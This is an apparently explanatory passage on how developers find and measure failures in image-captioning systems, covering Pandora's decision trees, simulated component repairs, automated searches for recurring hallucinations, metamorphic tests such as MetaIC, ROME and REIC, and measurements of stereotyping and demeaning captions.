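4. For each cluster, the program trains a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about a photograph that ends in a prediction of "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory".
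5. The program tests each tree on photographs that it kept out of the training. It divides the cluster into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part.

The tree chooses its questions by mutual information, which measures how much a feature X reduces uncertainty about the workers' verdict Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H is entropy. Suppose workers find 25 of 40 baseball captions satisfactory. The detector reports a kite in ten of the photographs, and only one of those ten has a satisfactory caption. Entropy is 0.95 bits before the split. After it, entropy is 0.47 bits for the kite photographs and 0.72 for the other 30, a weighted average of 0.66. Knowing whether the detector reported a kite therefore removes about 0.3 bits of uncertainty.

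These counts are invented, but the tree for one of the real baseball clusters did split on "kite". Captions in that cluster were mostly wrong when the detector reported a kite, and very good when it reported no kite and fewer than 12 objects.

A developer can give the trees four kinds of information. Content views describe when the captioner fails, and component views describe how. Either can use data from crowd workers or signals from the captioner itself.

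| | Crowd data | The system's own signals |
|---|---|---|
| Content view | Objects and activities that workers say the caption should mention | Words that the detector reported |
| Component view | Quality of each component's output, measured from workers' corrections | Confidence scores of each component |

Crowd data can produce warnings that a user understands. In the kitchen cluster, for instance, captions often failed when someone was standing, because workers preferred a more specific activity such as cooking. But nobody will have corrected the word list for a new photograph, so a live product has to rely on the system's own signals. One rule based on those signals, from a decision tree for all photographs, was that captions were more likely to fail when the detector's confidence in their words was 0.92 or less.

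### Results on 1,000 photographs

Nushi and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from COCO's validation set. Workers found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. The paper reports ten of the 30 clusters that Pandora made from the crowd data.

| Cluster | Satisfactory captions | Accuracy of the cluster's tree (content view) |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 100% | 100% |
| Baseball | 80.0% | 90.0% |
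| Trains | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Snowboard | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Desk | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| City scene | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Tennis | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Waterfront | 60.4% | 67.0% |
| Kitchen | 58.6% | 76.7% |
| Man (with phone, tie or hat) | 45.5% | 67.5% |
| All 30 clusters | 57.8% | 75.6% |

The paper does not give the number of photographs in each cluster, but the average is only 33. If every cluster had 33 photographs and the captioner did equally well on all kinds of picture, chance alone would typically put the worst of the 30 clusters near 40% satisfactory and the best near 75%. The 45.5% for "man" is within that range, so it is weak evidence of a particular problem with that cluster unless the cluster is much larger than average. Baseball is a little above the range and vegetables far above it. But even if all 33 captions in a vegetable cluster of 33 were satisfactory, the true failure rate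 could plausibly be as high as about 9%.

Nine of the ten clusters are above the overall figure of 57.8%. Many of the failures must therefore be in the "man" cluster, if it is large, or in the 20 clusters that the paper leaves out. The number of clusters also affects what a tester finds. *CB-SLICE*, a 2026 paper on finding failing slices, points out that its own method and similar ones depend strongly on this number, yet testers often choose it by rule of thumb because they lack the true slice labels needed to check it.

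Nushi and colleagues compared a tree for each cluster with one general tree for all photographs.

| Information given to the tree | One general tree | A tree for each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Content view, crowd data | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Content view, system signals | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| Component view, crowd data | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Component view, system signals | 67.8% | 78.0% |

Because 57.8% of captions were satisfactory, a program that always predicted "satisfactory" would be almost as accurate as the general tree, which was right 59.7% of the time. The trees for single clusters did improve on guessing, but by less than the jump to 75.6% suggests. Across the ten clusters in the first table, always guessing the more common verdict would be right 71.1% of the time on average, while the trees were right 81.4% of the time. The tree for trains was barely more accurate than guessing.

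Accuracy also gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight. For a blind user, a wrong caption without a warning is usually worse than a good caption with an unnecessary warning. A developer who wanted to use these trees for live warnings would need to know how many failures they miss, which the paper does not report.

The most useful findings may be the specific errors that the trees and rankings revealed. The detector reported a cat in 20% of photographs, but only 3.8% contained one. So at least 162 of its roughly 200 cat reports were false, and "cat" was among the features that best predicted whether a caption would be satisfactory. The detector made similar mistakes with baseball. Captions were satisfactory for 80.0% of photographs in the baseball cluster built from workers' lists, but for only 62.8% in the one built from the detector's words. The captioner did well on real baseball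 pictures but badly on many that the detector mistook for baseball.

### Simulating a repair before making it

A developer who knows when captions fail still does not know which component to repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had already studied that question on the same captioner in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, and Pandora reuses their data. To simulate a better component without building one, they had crowd workers correct one component's output, fed the corrected output back into the pipeline, and let the remaining components run as usual. Workers then judged the new captions.

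| Simulated repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the captioner's designers had expected to matter most. To correct the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions. In 46.1% of cases, no worker chose the caption that the system had ranked first. The repair could not help everywhere, because for 19.2% of photographs most workers found no good caption among the ten.

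Correcting the activities that the detector listed made the captions slightly worse overall. In a pipeline, better input to one component can make its output worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person, which was worse than the original. A developer who tested only the detector would have counted the correction as an improvement.

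The detector's errors were mostly false reports. Removing wrong words raised satisfaction to 66.8%, while adding missing words raised it only to 58.5%. This agrees with Pandora's later finding about cats.

These figures are upper limits, because the workers simulated nearly perfect components and a real repair would probably achieve less. The comparison also favours the reranker because it is the last component. When it is repaired, some people choose the caption and others judge that choice, whereas corrections to the detector still have to pass through two faulty components. The full set of corrections and judgements cost $1,850 for 1,000 photographs, including $900 for the language model, whose repair helped least.

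Workers rated the captions on a scale from 1 to 5. Satisfactory captions averaged 4.5 for accuracy and unsatisfactory ones 2.6, but the averages for language were 4.7 and 4.3. Most unsatisfactory captions were fluent, which is another problem for blind users because the wording gives them little warning of an error. Neither study reports that Microsoft changed the captioner or warned its users because of the results.

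### What still works on a single model

Nushi and colleagues designed Pandora for systems with separate components, such as a word detector and a reranker, whose output a person could correct. A VLM has no such components, and they left extending Pandora to single models for future work.

The content views still work, because they need only the photographs, the captions and people's judgements. Once people have listed what each photograph shows, a developer can cluster the photographs and train the same trees. Another model could make the lists more cheaply, but its errors could create false clusters, as the detector's did for baseball.

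The component views are mostly unavailable for a VLM. A developer can still use the probabilities that the VLM assigns to its own words as a confidence signal, if the service reveals them. Simulated repair is harder to replace. A developer can ask the VLM to list the objects in a photograph, correct the list, and then ask for a caption based on it. But the VLM still has the image and may ignore the list, so an unchanged caption would not show that it had recognized the objects correctly.

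One verdict per caption is also too coarse for the longer captions that VLMs write, so *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination detectors, labels each sentence separately. Most of the captioners in it made more errors on images of text and on illustrations than on buildings and scenery. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences, perhaps because the first often gives only a general description. Checking only first sentences would therefore underestimate the error rate.

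### Automatic searches and their false leads

*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, searches for recurring hallucinations in two stages, without access to the captioner's internals.

1. The program splits all the captions into sentences and groups sentences with similar meanings. A VLM checks each sentence against its image. The group with the most errors gives the suspected hallucination, such as "a television".
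2. The program takes the images whose captions contain that statement, groups those that look alike, and finds the group where the statement is most often wrong. A language model then names what the images share, such as "a desk".

The result is a description of the failure that a user can act on: when an image contains a desk, the captioner tends to mention a television that isn't there.

To measure Symbal's accuracy, Varma and colleagues planted one such error in each of 420 collections of captioned images. Symbal found both the false statement and its visual cue in 63.8% of the collections overall, with 69.7% on everyday photographs and 28.3% on chest X-rays. It had five guesses for the statement and five for the cue, so even a success can leave a tester with 25 combinations to check. With one guess for each, accuracy was 49.2% on photographs and 6.7% on X-rays.

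Symbal had more trouble finding the condition than the false statement. On photographs, it named the false statement within five guesses in 94.2% of collections, so most of its failures came from not finding the condition. Every collection contained a planted error, so the test does not show how often Symbal would report errors in correct captions. Some planted errors were implausible, such as a zebra in pictures of keyboards. A captioner's own errors tend to be more believable, which makes them harder to detect.

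Varma and colleagues also ran Symbal on real captions. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was 13.5 times as likely to mention a television that wasn't there when a desk was present. The 13-billion-parameter version had nearly the same fault, so a larger model did not fix it. In a public collection of machine-written captions, the captions were 121 times as likely to mention a nonexistent printer when the image showed a computer monitor. Such ratios can make a fault sound worse than it is, so a tester also needs the underlying rates. A rise from 1 caption in 10,000 to about 1 in 80 is also a factor of 121.

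The same VLM that helped find these patterns also labelled the errors used to confirm them. For one pattern, in which captions of bus pictures mention handbags that aren't there, a person checked 215 captions and agreed with the VLM's labels on 96.3% of them. This check supports the handbag result, which is only one of the paper's nine examples.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, searched for failures in question answering instead of captions. They trained one VLM, the questioner, to write questions about 1,000 COCO photographs that a target VLM would answer wrongly. A third VLM checked the questions and answers and supplied the reward:

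R = a × (D₁ + D₂) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. D₁ and D₂ measure how much a question differs from earlier ones in meaning and in its opening words. The sizes of the reward and the penalty are set by a and b. The questioner's reward is therefore highest for a valid, unfamiliar question that the target gets wrong.

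The target, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, wrongly answered 47.6% of valid questions from the trained questioner, compared with 32.2% from an untrained one. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a user would get a wrong answer, because the questioner was trying to cause errors. Removing the two terms that reward variety raised the failure rate to 66.7%, but made the search less useful because the questioner kept repeating a few templates such as "How many".

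About 17% of the trained questioner's questions were invalid, for instance because they had no clear answer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the final judgements. People agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether an answer was wrong, so some of the reported failures are probably correct answers. Jain and colleagues call this agreement strong, but two judges guessing at random would agree half the time if right and wrong answers were about equally common.

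The search is more useful for comparing versions of a model. With the same questioner, errors in spotting fine differences fell from 58.2% with the 3-billion-parameter model to 12.2% with the newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but errors in reading signs fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%. A developer who updated a product could drop some warnings but would need to keep others.

For object detectors, *GH-ESD* (2025) adds an explicit check on suspected failure conditions. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, a VLM finds objects that meet them, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common under those conditions. Captioning tests could do the same with new photographs. About 100 per condition would measure its failure rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

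Some developers now search for failures while training a model. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which describes a small VLM for use on devices, a stronger VLM searches for the small one's weaknesses and catalogues each one with a severity score and the prompts that trigger it.

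## Testing captions without answer keys: MetaIC, ROME and REIC

Pandora needs people to judge every caption, which is seldom practical for a developer with 50,000 photographs from a product trial and no reference captions. A metamorphic test instead checks a relation between the captions F(x) and F(x′) that a captioner F produces for a photograph x and its edited copy x′. The tester has to know how the edit changed the picture, but not what either caption should say.

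If the relation fails, at least one of the two captions is probably wrong, although the test doesn't show which. If it holds, both captions may still be wrong in the same way, as when a captioner calls a fox a dog before and after the edit.

Without answer keys, a test needs a relation that correct captions satisfy, and finding one is the hard part. The simplest candidate is that mild damage to an image should leave its caption unchanged. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*, tried this with blur, shear and changes in brightness and contrast, using an older tool called DeepTest. People found a real error in only 12.9% to 41.2% of the caption pairs it flagged, depending on the test, presumably because a captioner can reword a correct caption. The paper's own method, MetaIC, compares only the objects that the captions name, as do two later methods,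 ROME and REIC.

S(c) is the set of objects that caption c names. For example, if a photograph shows a woman and a dog at opposite ends of a bench, with a bicycle against the wall behind them, and the captioner writes "A woman and a dog on a bench", then S(c) is {woman, dog, bench}. All three methods can start from this photograph.

### MetaIC: adding an object

MetaIC works in four steps.

1. A segmentation program cuts objects out of other photographs to build a stock of animals, vehicles, furniture and so on.
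2. MetaIC picks one at random and resizes it to between 0.8 and 1.3 times the typical area of the objects already in the picture. If one of those objects fills 40% or more of the picture, the new object is much smaller.
3. It pastes the object in at four positions, which cover none, up to 15%, 15–30% and 30–45% of the largest existing object. (It measures this on rectangles drawn round the objects.)
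4. It captions the original and the edited pictures and compares the objects named.

If o is the pasted object, the object rule is

S(F(x′)) = S(F(x)) ∪ {o},

so the new caption must name everything the old one named, plus o, and nothing else. A number rule covers singular and plural. If the old caption did not mention o's class, the new one must use the singular, and if it did, the new one must use the plural. Other objects keep the form they had.

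If MetaIC pastes a cat beside the bench, the caption "A woman, a dog and a cat on a bench" passes. "A woman and two dogs on a bench" breaks the object rule, because the cat is missing, and the number rule, because the number of dogs has changed from one to two.

Yu and colleagues made 1,000 pairings of background and object, each with four positions, and ran them through Microsoft's Azure captioning service and five research models. Two authors then read every flagged pair and confirmed that 16,825 contained real errors. Precision, the share of flagged pairs that contain a real error, ranged from 84.9% to 98.4% across systems and positions.

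The six systems received 24,000 pairs in all, so about 70% of the pairs contained a confirmed error. That is a high rate for captioners that did well on standard tests, but the pasted pictures explain much of it. Only 120 of the 16,825 issues came from an error in the caption of the original photograph. MetaIC's results therefore mostly show how the systems caption pictures with something pasted onto them, rather than ordinary pictures.

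### ROME: removing an object

Many of those pictures show scenes that could not exist. *ROME* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a horse on a roof and a spoon larger than a person. Its method removes objects instead of adding them. It masks an object, and an inpainting program, LaMa, fills the hole with plausible background. It then repeats this on the result, so one photograph yields many pairs of "before" and "after" pictures. A photograph with n removable objects can yield 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs, or 6,305 for eight objects.

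Let D be the set of removed objects, and write A \ B for whatever is in A but not in B. The object rule has two parts:

S(F(x′)) ⊆ S(F(x)) and S(F(x)) \ S(F(x′)) ⊆ D.

The caption of the "after" picture may name nothing new, and may drop only what ROME removed. A separate class rule applies when ROME has removed the only example of a class. If G is the set of such classes,

S(F(x′)) ⊆ S(F(x)) \ G,

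so the new caption must not mention them at all.

Suppose ROME removes the dog from the bench. The new caption "A woman on a bench" passes, but "A woman and a dog on a bench" breaks the class rule. "A woman on a bench near a bicycle" is accurate but breaks the object rule because the caption written before the removal left out the bicycle. A person then has to decide whether that omission was an error or a reasonable choice.

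Yu and colleagues recruited 24 people to rate how natural the pictures looked, from 1 (highly unnatural) to 4 (natural), with 1,000 pictures in each group. Unedited COCO photographs averaged 3.56, ROME's pictures 3.33, and MetaIC's 1.41 without overlap and 1.37 with it. ROME clearly fixed the unnatural look of MetaIC's pictures, which was the earlier method's most visible fault.

The fix has drawbacks. MetaIC pastes in an object whose class it knows, so it can catch a captioner that leaves the object out. ROME has no known class to check for, so if both captions leave out the bicycle, it reports no error. ROME also never removes the largest object, because LaMa fills large holes badly, so removal never tests the main subject of a picture.

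ROME's results also come from only 226 original photographs, which the study used to make 9,250 pairs, about 41 per photograph. If the caption of one original is wrong, the same mistake can be flagged in many of its pairs. The 9,121 confirmed issues therefore represent far fewer independent failures.

### REIC: keeping part of the picture

MetaIC and ROME don't need reference captions, but they do need other labels. In *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction*, Xie, Li and Chen (2023) point out that MetaIC relies on people having drawn boxes round the objects in each background, and ROME on outlines and class names. A developer with 50,000 raw photographs has none of these. Xie, Li and Chen have revised the paper since first posting it in 2023, and the description of REIC below follows the third version.

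1. REIC takes the nouns from the original caption and uses an object detector to find each one in the picture.
2. If the detector finds no match for a noun, REIC covers each detected region in turn, once with blur, once with a black block and once with inpainting. It captions all three versions. If the noun disappears from all three captions, REIC records that region as the object's position.
3. It crops the picture, stretches it along one axis or rotates it by up to 30 degrees, trimming whatever falls outside the frame.
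4. It works out how much of each named object is left. An object with at least 90% of its area left counts as kept, and one with at most 20% left counts as gone. REIC does not check anything in between.

If K is the set of kept objects and G the set of objects that are gone, the rules are

- every o in K must be in S(F(x′));
- no o in G may be in S(F(x′));
- if K contains every object in S(F(x)), then S(F(x′)) = S(F(x)).

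Suppose REIC crops off the right-hand side of the example picture, removing the dog but keeping the woman and 70% of the bench. The new caption must mention the woman, must not mention the dog, and may or may not mention the bench. If REIC crops less and keeps the woman, the dog and the whole bench, the new caption must name exactly those three. "A dog on a bench" would fail because it leaves out the woman.

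REIC can choose among many crops of the same photograph. It gives priority to crops that leave few objects half cut off, and then to crops that differ most from those already chosen. With VinVL, one of the research models, 900 crops chosen this way included 519 partly cut objects, compared with 1,518 when the first crop of each photograph was random.

Xie and colleagues argue that their pictures stay realistic because nothing in them is artificial. That seems right for crops. A blind user may well hold a phone at an angle, so moderate rotation is plausible too. Stretching can make objects up to two-thirds longer in one direction, which is closer to a synthetic corruption than to a photograph someone would take. Xie and colleagues support their claim with examples and report no ratings like those for ROME.

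Without labels, locating an unmatched noun also takes extra captions from the system under test. If the detector finds ten regions, it takes 30, which can get expensive on a paid service. On one model, REIC took about 3.2 to 3.5 seconds per edited picture, and ROME took 0.9. REIC's rules also do not count objects, so a caption that mentions two dogs passes when the picture shows only one.

Using the captioner to locate objects can hide the errors a tester wants to find. Suppose a captioner mentions a television whenever an image contains a desk, as LLaVA-1.5 tended to. The detector finds no television, so REIC covers regions of the image to locate it. Covering the desk removes the word "television" from the caption, so REIC records the desk as the television's position. REIC then requires a television in the caption of every crop that keeps the desk. The captioner mentions one, so the test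 passes.

### What human checkers confirmed

The table gives the number of flagged pairs and the number that people confirmed. The REIC figures are totals across its crops, stretches and rotations of 300 COCO photographs. The ROME study used Show, Attend and Tell, and the REIC study used an older, related model, Show and Tell.

| System | ROME: flagged | Confirmed | Precision | REIC: flagged | Confirmed | Precision |
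|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | 1,979 | 1,824 | 92.2% | 991 | 909 | 91.7% |
| VinVL | 1,891 | 1,673 | 88.5% | 822 | 740 | 90.0% |
| OFA | 1,794 | 1,634 | 91.1% | 669 | 568 | 84.9% |
| Azure | 1,895 | 1,670 | 88.1% | 874 | 795 | 91.0% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 2,683 | 2,320 | 86.5% | | | |
| Show and Tell | | | | 971 | 914 | 94.1% |
| All five | 10,242 | 9,121 | 89.1% | 4,327 | 3,926 | 90.7% |

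Yu and colleagues also ran MetaIC, without overlap, on ROME's five systems. It flagged 4,306 pairs, and people confirmed 4,024 of them, or 93.5%. Its precision was 99.0% on Show, Attend and Tell and 97.7% on Azure, well above ROME's, but higher precision alone doesn't make MetaIC the better test for those two systems.

But precision depends on how often the captions are wrong. In one batch of 1,000 pairs in the original MetaIC study, 948 contained a confirmed error, so flagging pairs from that batch at random would have had a precision of about 95%. The ROME paper suggests that such rates occur because Azure and Show, Attend and Tell often leave out an object that looks out of place, and every such omission counts as a correct alarm. REIC's precision is better evidence that its rules separate good pairs from bad ones, because the checkers judged that only about 34% of its COCO pairs broke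 the rules.

Xie and colleagues ran all three methods on the same 300 COCO photographs.

| Edit | Usable photographs | Edited pictures | Confirmed, Show and Tell | Confirmed, VinVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaIC, insertion | 46 | 121 | 116 (96%) | 58 (48%) |
| ROME, removal | 256 | 654 | 131 (20%) | 86 (13%) |
| REIC, crop | 300 | 900 | 292 (32%) | 200 (22%) |
| REIC, stretch | 300 | 900 | 320 (36%) | 277 (31%) |
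| REIC, rotation | 300 | 900 | 302 (34%) | 263 (29%) |

They conclude that REIC finds more errors in a given set of photographs. This is true and useful, but it is partly because REIC made more pictures from the photographs. MetaIC found the most errors per edited picture, but its pictures were the least like what a user would send. The fivefold range in the Show and Tell column also shows why none of these percentages can serve as a product's failure rate.

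People read both the pairs that REIC flagged and the pairs it didn't, so the study can also report recall, the share of real violations that REIC caught. On the COCO photographs, it caught 3,926 of 4,597, or 85%. This figure covers only pairs that break the rules. If a captioner makes the same mistake in both captions, the pair breaks no rule, so REIC may well catch much less than 85% of all wrong captions.

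The studies found different mixes of errors. MetaIC found wrong names, omissions and wrong numbers of objects. Of the 9,417 individual errors that ROME exposed, 41% were wrong names, 34% omissions, 23% wrong numbers and 2% wrong actions, such as a dog "tied to" a backpack. Of the errors REIC found in the four research models' captions of COCO photographs, about 76% were omissions, 20% wrong names and 4% fabrications, where the caption still mentions an object that the edit removed.

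The large share of omissions needs careful interpretation because these captions name between two and three objects on average and so must leave most things out. A captioner that mentions a chair in a picture but drops it after a slight rotation is inconsistent, but a user who hears one caption is worse off only if the chair mattered. The checkers in the MetaIC study followed COCO's instruction to describe all the important parts of a scene, which leaves room for judgement about what is important. In all three studies, separate checkers agreed well with one another, which shows that they applied a similar standard, but blind users may not share it.

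Fabrications are rarer than naming errors but more serious, because they are hallucinations. Xie and colleagues observe that stronger models made far fewer naming errors (122 for OFA, 429 for Show and Tell) but not many fewer fabrications (57 and 73). Judging by another of their tables, cropping may expose more fabrications simply because it removes more objects, although they suggest the reason is that cropping is more flexible. For Show and Tell, cropping removed 338 named objects, of which 49 (14%) stayed in the caption, and rotation removed 40, of which six (15%) stayed. Over all three edits, Show and Tell kept 16% of the removed objects in its captions and VinVL, the stronger of the two, kept 7%, so VinVL did much better on this measure. ROME's class rule should catch the same fault, although the ROME paper does not report fabrications as a separate kind of error.

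Yu and colleagues also tested two commercial products on 100 pictures that had caused errors elsewhere. PowerPoint's automatic descriptions had errors for 46 of the pictures and Facebook's for 57, including six that Facebook did not describe. Most of the errors were omissions. The study did not test a matching set of ordinary pictures, so it can't show whether these were harder than usual for the two products. One author worked at Microsoft Research, but the paper reports no change to either product.

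### Where the false alarms come from

A flagged pair is a false alarm when neither caption is wrong. Of the 10,242 pairs that ROME flagged, 1,121 were false alarms, which Yu and colleagues sorted by cause.

| Cause | Share of ROME's false alarms |
|---|---|
| The grammar tool misread a word, such as "sheep" as singular | 44% |
| The removed object was too minor to need a mention | 29% |
| Inpainting spoiled something else in the picture | 19% |
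| The synonym list was wrong, as when it matched "bed" with "wall" | 8% |

More than half of ROME's false alarms came from processing the words in captions, and a fifth came from editing the picture. MetaIC and REIC have similar trouble with words. MetaIC raised a false alarm when a captioner called a pasted bird a parrot, and another when it parsed "a pair of scissors" as a plural. REIC treated an "outfit" and a "shirt" as different objects, and treated "background" as an object.

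When Xie and colleagues turned off REIC's synonym tools, so that only identical words counted as a match, precision on VinVL's captions of cropped pictures fell from 81.9% to 53.2%. A developer today could use a language model to determine whether two captions name the same things, but would need to check a sample of its results by hand.

Bad edits may matter more than the 19% suggests. Xie and colleagues show one picture in which ROME removed a cat's body but left its head, and another in which it removed oranges but left their shadows. If a captioner writes "a cat" for the first picture, the caption violates the class rule even though it is reasonable. The class rule was less reliable than ROME's object rule, with a precision of 78.4% to 89.2% across the five systems, compared with 93.3% to 97.3%.

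The count of false alarms also leaves out MetaIC's main weakness, which is that its test images can be unrealistic. When a captioner overlooks an elephant that MetaIC has pasted into the sky, the checkers record a real error, and precision goes up. The caption is incomplete, but precision doesn't measure whether the error is worth delaying a release. A developer could have people rate the pictures for naturalness, as the ROME study did, and then report errors separately for those that pass.

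### Retraining on the failures

Insertion and removal both produce new pictures that developers can use for training once people have captioned them. In the MetaIC study, retraining the smaller Oscar model on corrected examples raised its BLEU score by 1.2% and its CIDEr score by 2.5%. In the ROME study, retraining on 1,000 corrected pictures raised Oscar's BLEU score from 40.5 to 40.9 (1.0%) and its CIDEr score from 137.6 to 140.8 (2.3%). The paper's introduction gives gains of 1.5% and 2.0%, which do not match its results table. SPICE, a score that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references, rose by more than 8% in both studies. The REIC paper reports no retraining.

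These gains are hard to interpret. ROME's results table compares the retrained model only with the original, so the benefit may come partly from 65,000 more training steps rather than from the particular pictures. In the *VisMoDAI* experiment with snow, pictures chosen at random gave nearly the same benefit as carefully chosen ones. The scores also measure agreement with human captions of ordinary photographs, and neither study reports rerunning its metamorphic test on the retrained model, which would have shown directly whether the failures became rarer.

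The same tests can find errors in the human captions that serve as an answer key. If a captioner names an object both before and after an image is edited, but the human caption omits it, the human caption is worth checking. MetaIC found 151 faulty captions this way among 6,662 captioned training images from COCO, and ROME found 219. MetaIC's examples included "at" for "cat", a frisbee described as a pizza, and a complaint that a worker had typed in place of a caption.

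### When the caption is a paragraph

The captioners in these studies write one short sentence, whereas many VLMs describe a picture in a paragraph. Xie and colleagues leave large language models to future work, and none of the three studies tests whether the rules still work on longer descriptions. The form of the rules suggests that only some of them would.

Rules that compare whole sets of objects will probably fail. Suppose a photograph contains 20 minor objects, and a VLM mentions each with a probability of 80%, independently each time it writes a description. For one object, the chance that both descriptions mention it or both leave it out is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The chance that the two descriptions agree on all 20 objects is therefore

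0.68²⁰ ≈ 0.0004.

ROME's object rule allows the two descriptions to differ only in what ROME removed. More than 99.9% of pairs would therefore break it, even if every statement in both descriptions were true and the edit affected none of the 20 objects. The rules in MetaIC and REIC that require equal sets would do no better. Even if the VLM mentioned each object with 95% probability, about 86% of pairs would break ROME's rule. Real VLMs do not choose objects independently, so the exact figures mean little, but the problem grows with the number of objects a description could mention.

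Rules about one known object should be more reliable. If an edit has removed the only dog, no description of any length should say that a dog is there. A list of nouns is not enough to check this, because acceptable descriptions can still contain the word, as in "There is no dog on the bench" or "a lead lies on the ground, perhaps for a dog". A language model or a person has to judge whether the description asserts that a dog is present.

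Insertion also becomes harder to judge. A capable VLM may write that an inserted cat "appears to have been pasted into the photograph". This is a very good description, but it would pass MetaIC's rule only if the rest of the paragraph named exactly the same objects as before the insertion.

Before using these tests on a VLM, a developer can measure how much its descriptions vary without any edit by having it describe each photograph twice and counting how often each rule fails. If ROME's object rule fails on 60% of unedited pairs and 63% of edited ones, nearly all the failures it reports are noise. If the VLM mentions a dog in 1% of descriptions of photographs that never contained one, but in 12% of descriptions after ROME has removed a dog, noise doesn't explain the increase. The developer can then check those pictures for leftover shadows, leads and heads before attributing the errors to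 the VLM.

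## Measuring captions that demean, stereotype or leave people out

MetaIC, ROME and REIC count every wrong name as one error, so calling a person an animal counts the same as calling a dog a cat, though the first can do far more harm, especially to some groups. Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Racists have long compared Black people to gorillas, so the tag was an insult in a way it would not have been for white people. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues surveyed people about errors in image search and found that some errors were more harmful than others and that not all of them reflected stereotypes.

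A caption can also do harm without containing an error. Suppose a captioner writes "A doctor at a desk" for photographs of male doctors and "A smiling woman at a desk" for photographs of female doctors. Every caption may be true, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites image taggers that do this, applying more profession tags to men and more appearance tags to women. The harm comes from the pattern, which suggests that work matters more for men and looks more for women.

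Both cases are representational harms, which occur when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others and so affects what people believe about them. Representational harm differs from allocational harm, in which people unfairly lose an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, and from unequal error rates by ethnicity in face search, where a wrong match affects a particular person.

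### Racial differences in COCO captions

To look for such patterns, a tester needs to know the gender and skin colour of the people in each photograph. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had crowd workers label 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photographs. Three workers judged each person's gender as male, female or "unsure", and rated skin colour on a six-point scale. The researchers then divided the scale into "lighter" and "darker". Each photograph generally took the label of the largest person in it. By this count, 64.6% of the photographs showed lighter-skinned people and 7.0% showed darker-skinned people. Only 226 photographs, or 1.4%, showed darker-skinned women.

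COCO's caption writers mentioned race for an estimated 0.54% of people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white, so they seem to have treated white as the default.

Zhao and colleagues tested six captioners trained on COCO. Four had CIDEr scores 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on photographs of lighter-skinned people, but SPICE showed no clear difference for any of them. Because CIDEr depends heavily on wording, the gap may reflect how people worded the reference captions more than what the captioners recognised.

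The two groups also appeared in different scenes, with lighter-skinned people more often indoors. To allow for this, the researchers masked the people, matched photographs with similar backgrounds and kept the 876 photographs in the closest pairs. They trained a program to predict from a caption's words which group the photograph showed. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random photograph of a darker-skinned person above a random one of a lighter-skinned person, so random guessing would score 50%. The program scored 61.8% on human captions and between 62.8% and 68.0% on captions from the captioning systems.

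Zhao and colleagues conclude that more advanced captioners differ more in their wording between groups, but the evidence is weak. AoANet's 68.0% is within the margin of error of the 65.9% for FC, one of the older models, and Oscar, another newer model, scored only 64.4%. One of the words that helped separate the groups was "road", as opposed to "street", and it is hard to see whom that difference harms.

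### Starting from the harm

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of the earlier work and starts instead from five types of harm, taken from an earlier version of Katzman and colleagues' study. The examples below adapt that study's tags to captions.

| Type of harm | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Imposes an identity on someone without consent | "A woman" for a person who is non-binary |
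| Reifying groups | Treats the link between looks and a social group as natural | Choosing "man" or "woman" by hair length |
| Stereotyping | Repeats an oversimplified belief about a group | "A nurse" for a female doctor |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise people, or things tied to their identity | "A candle holder" for a menorah |
| Demeaning | Casts a group as less worthy of respect | "People in costumes" for a religious wedding |

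Wang and colleagues tried their measurements on VinVL, the captioner that the ROME and REIC studies also used. It captioned 17,360 COCO photographs and 14,560 images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with text adapted from the descriptions on their web pages. The researchers state that they were developing measurements, not auditing VinVL, so their figures don't show whether it was fit for release.

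Each COCO photograph had four records: labels from people, labels from VinVL's vision component, human captions and VinVL's caption. Comparing them helps to locate a fault. If the vision component detects a person whom VinVL's caption leaves out, the omission must come from the language component or the human captions used to train it.

The main paper gives results for stereotyping and demeaning. It puts the other three types in a supplement because their measurements resemble existing tests for object detection and tagging.

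### Counting stereotypes and demeaning words

One test for stereotyping looks for words that a caption should not contain, because they may come from a stereotype. Such a word may name something that can't be seen, such as a mood, name something absent from the picture, or be more specific than the picture justifies. VinVL's captions contained at least one such word for 65% of the COCO photographs and 79% of the Conceptual Captions images. Wang and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, since the test also counts words that have nothing to do with stereotypes, such as "street" where a person had labelled a "road", which it treated as too specific.

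To find the cases worth reading, they scored each word w by its association with a social group g:

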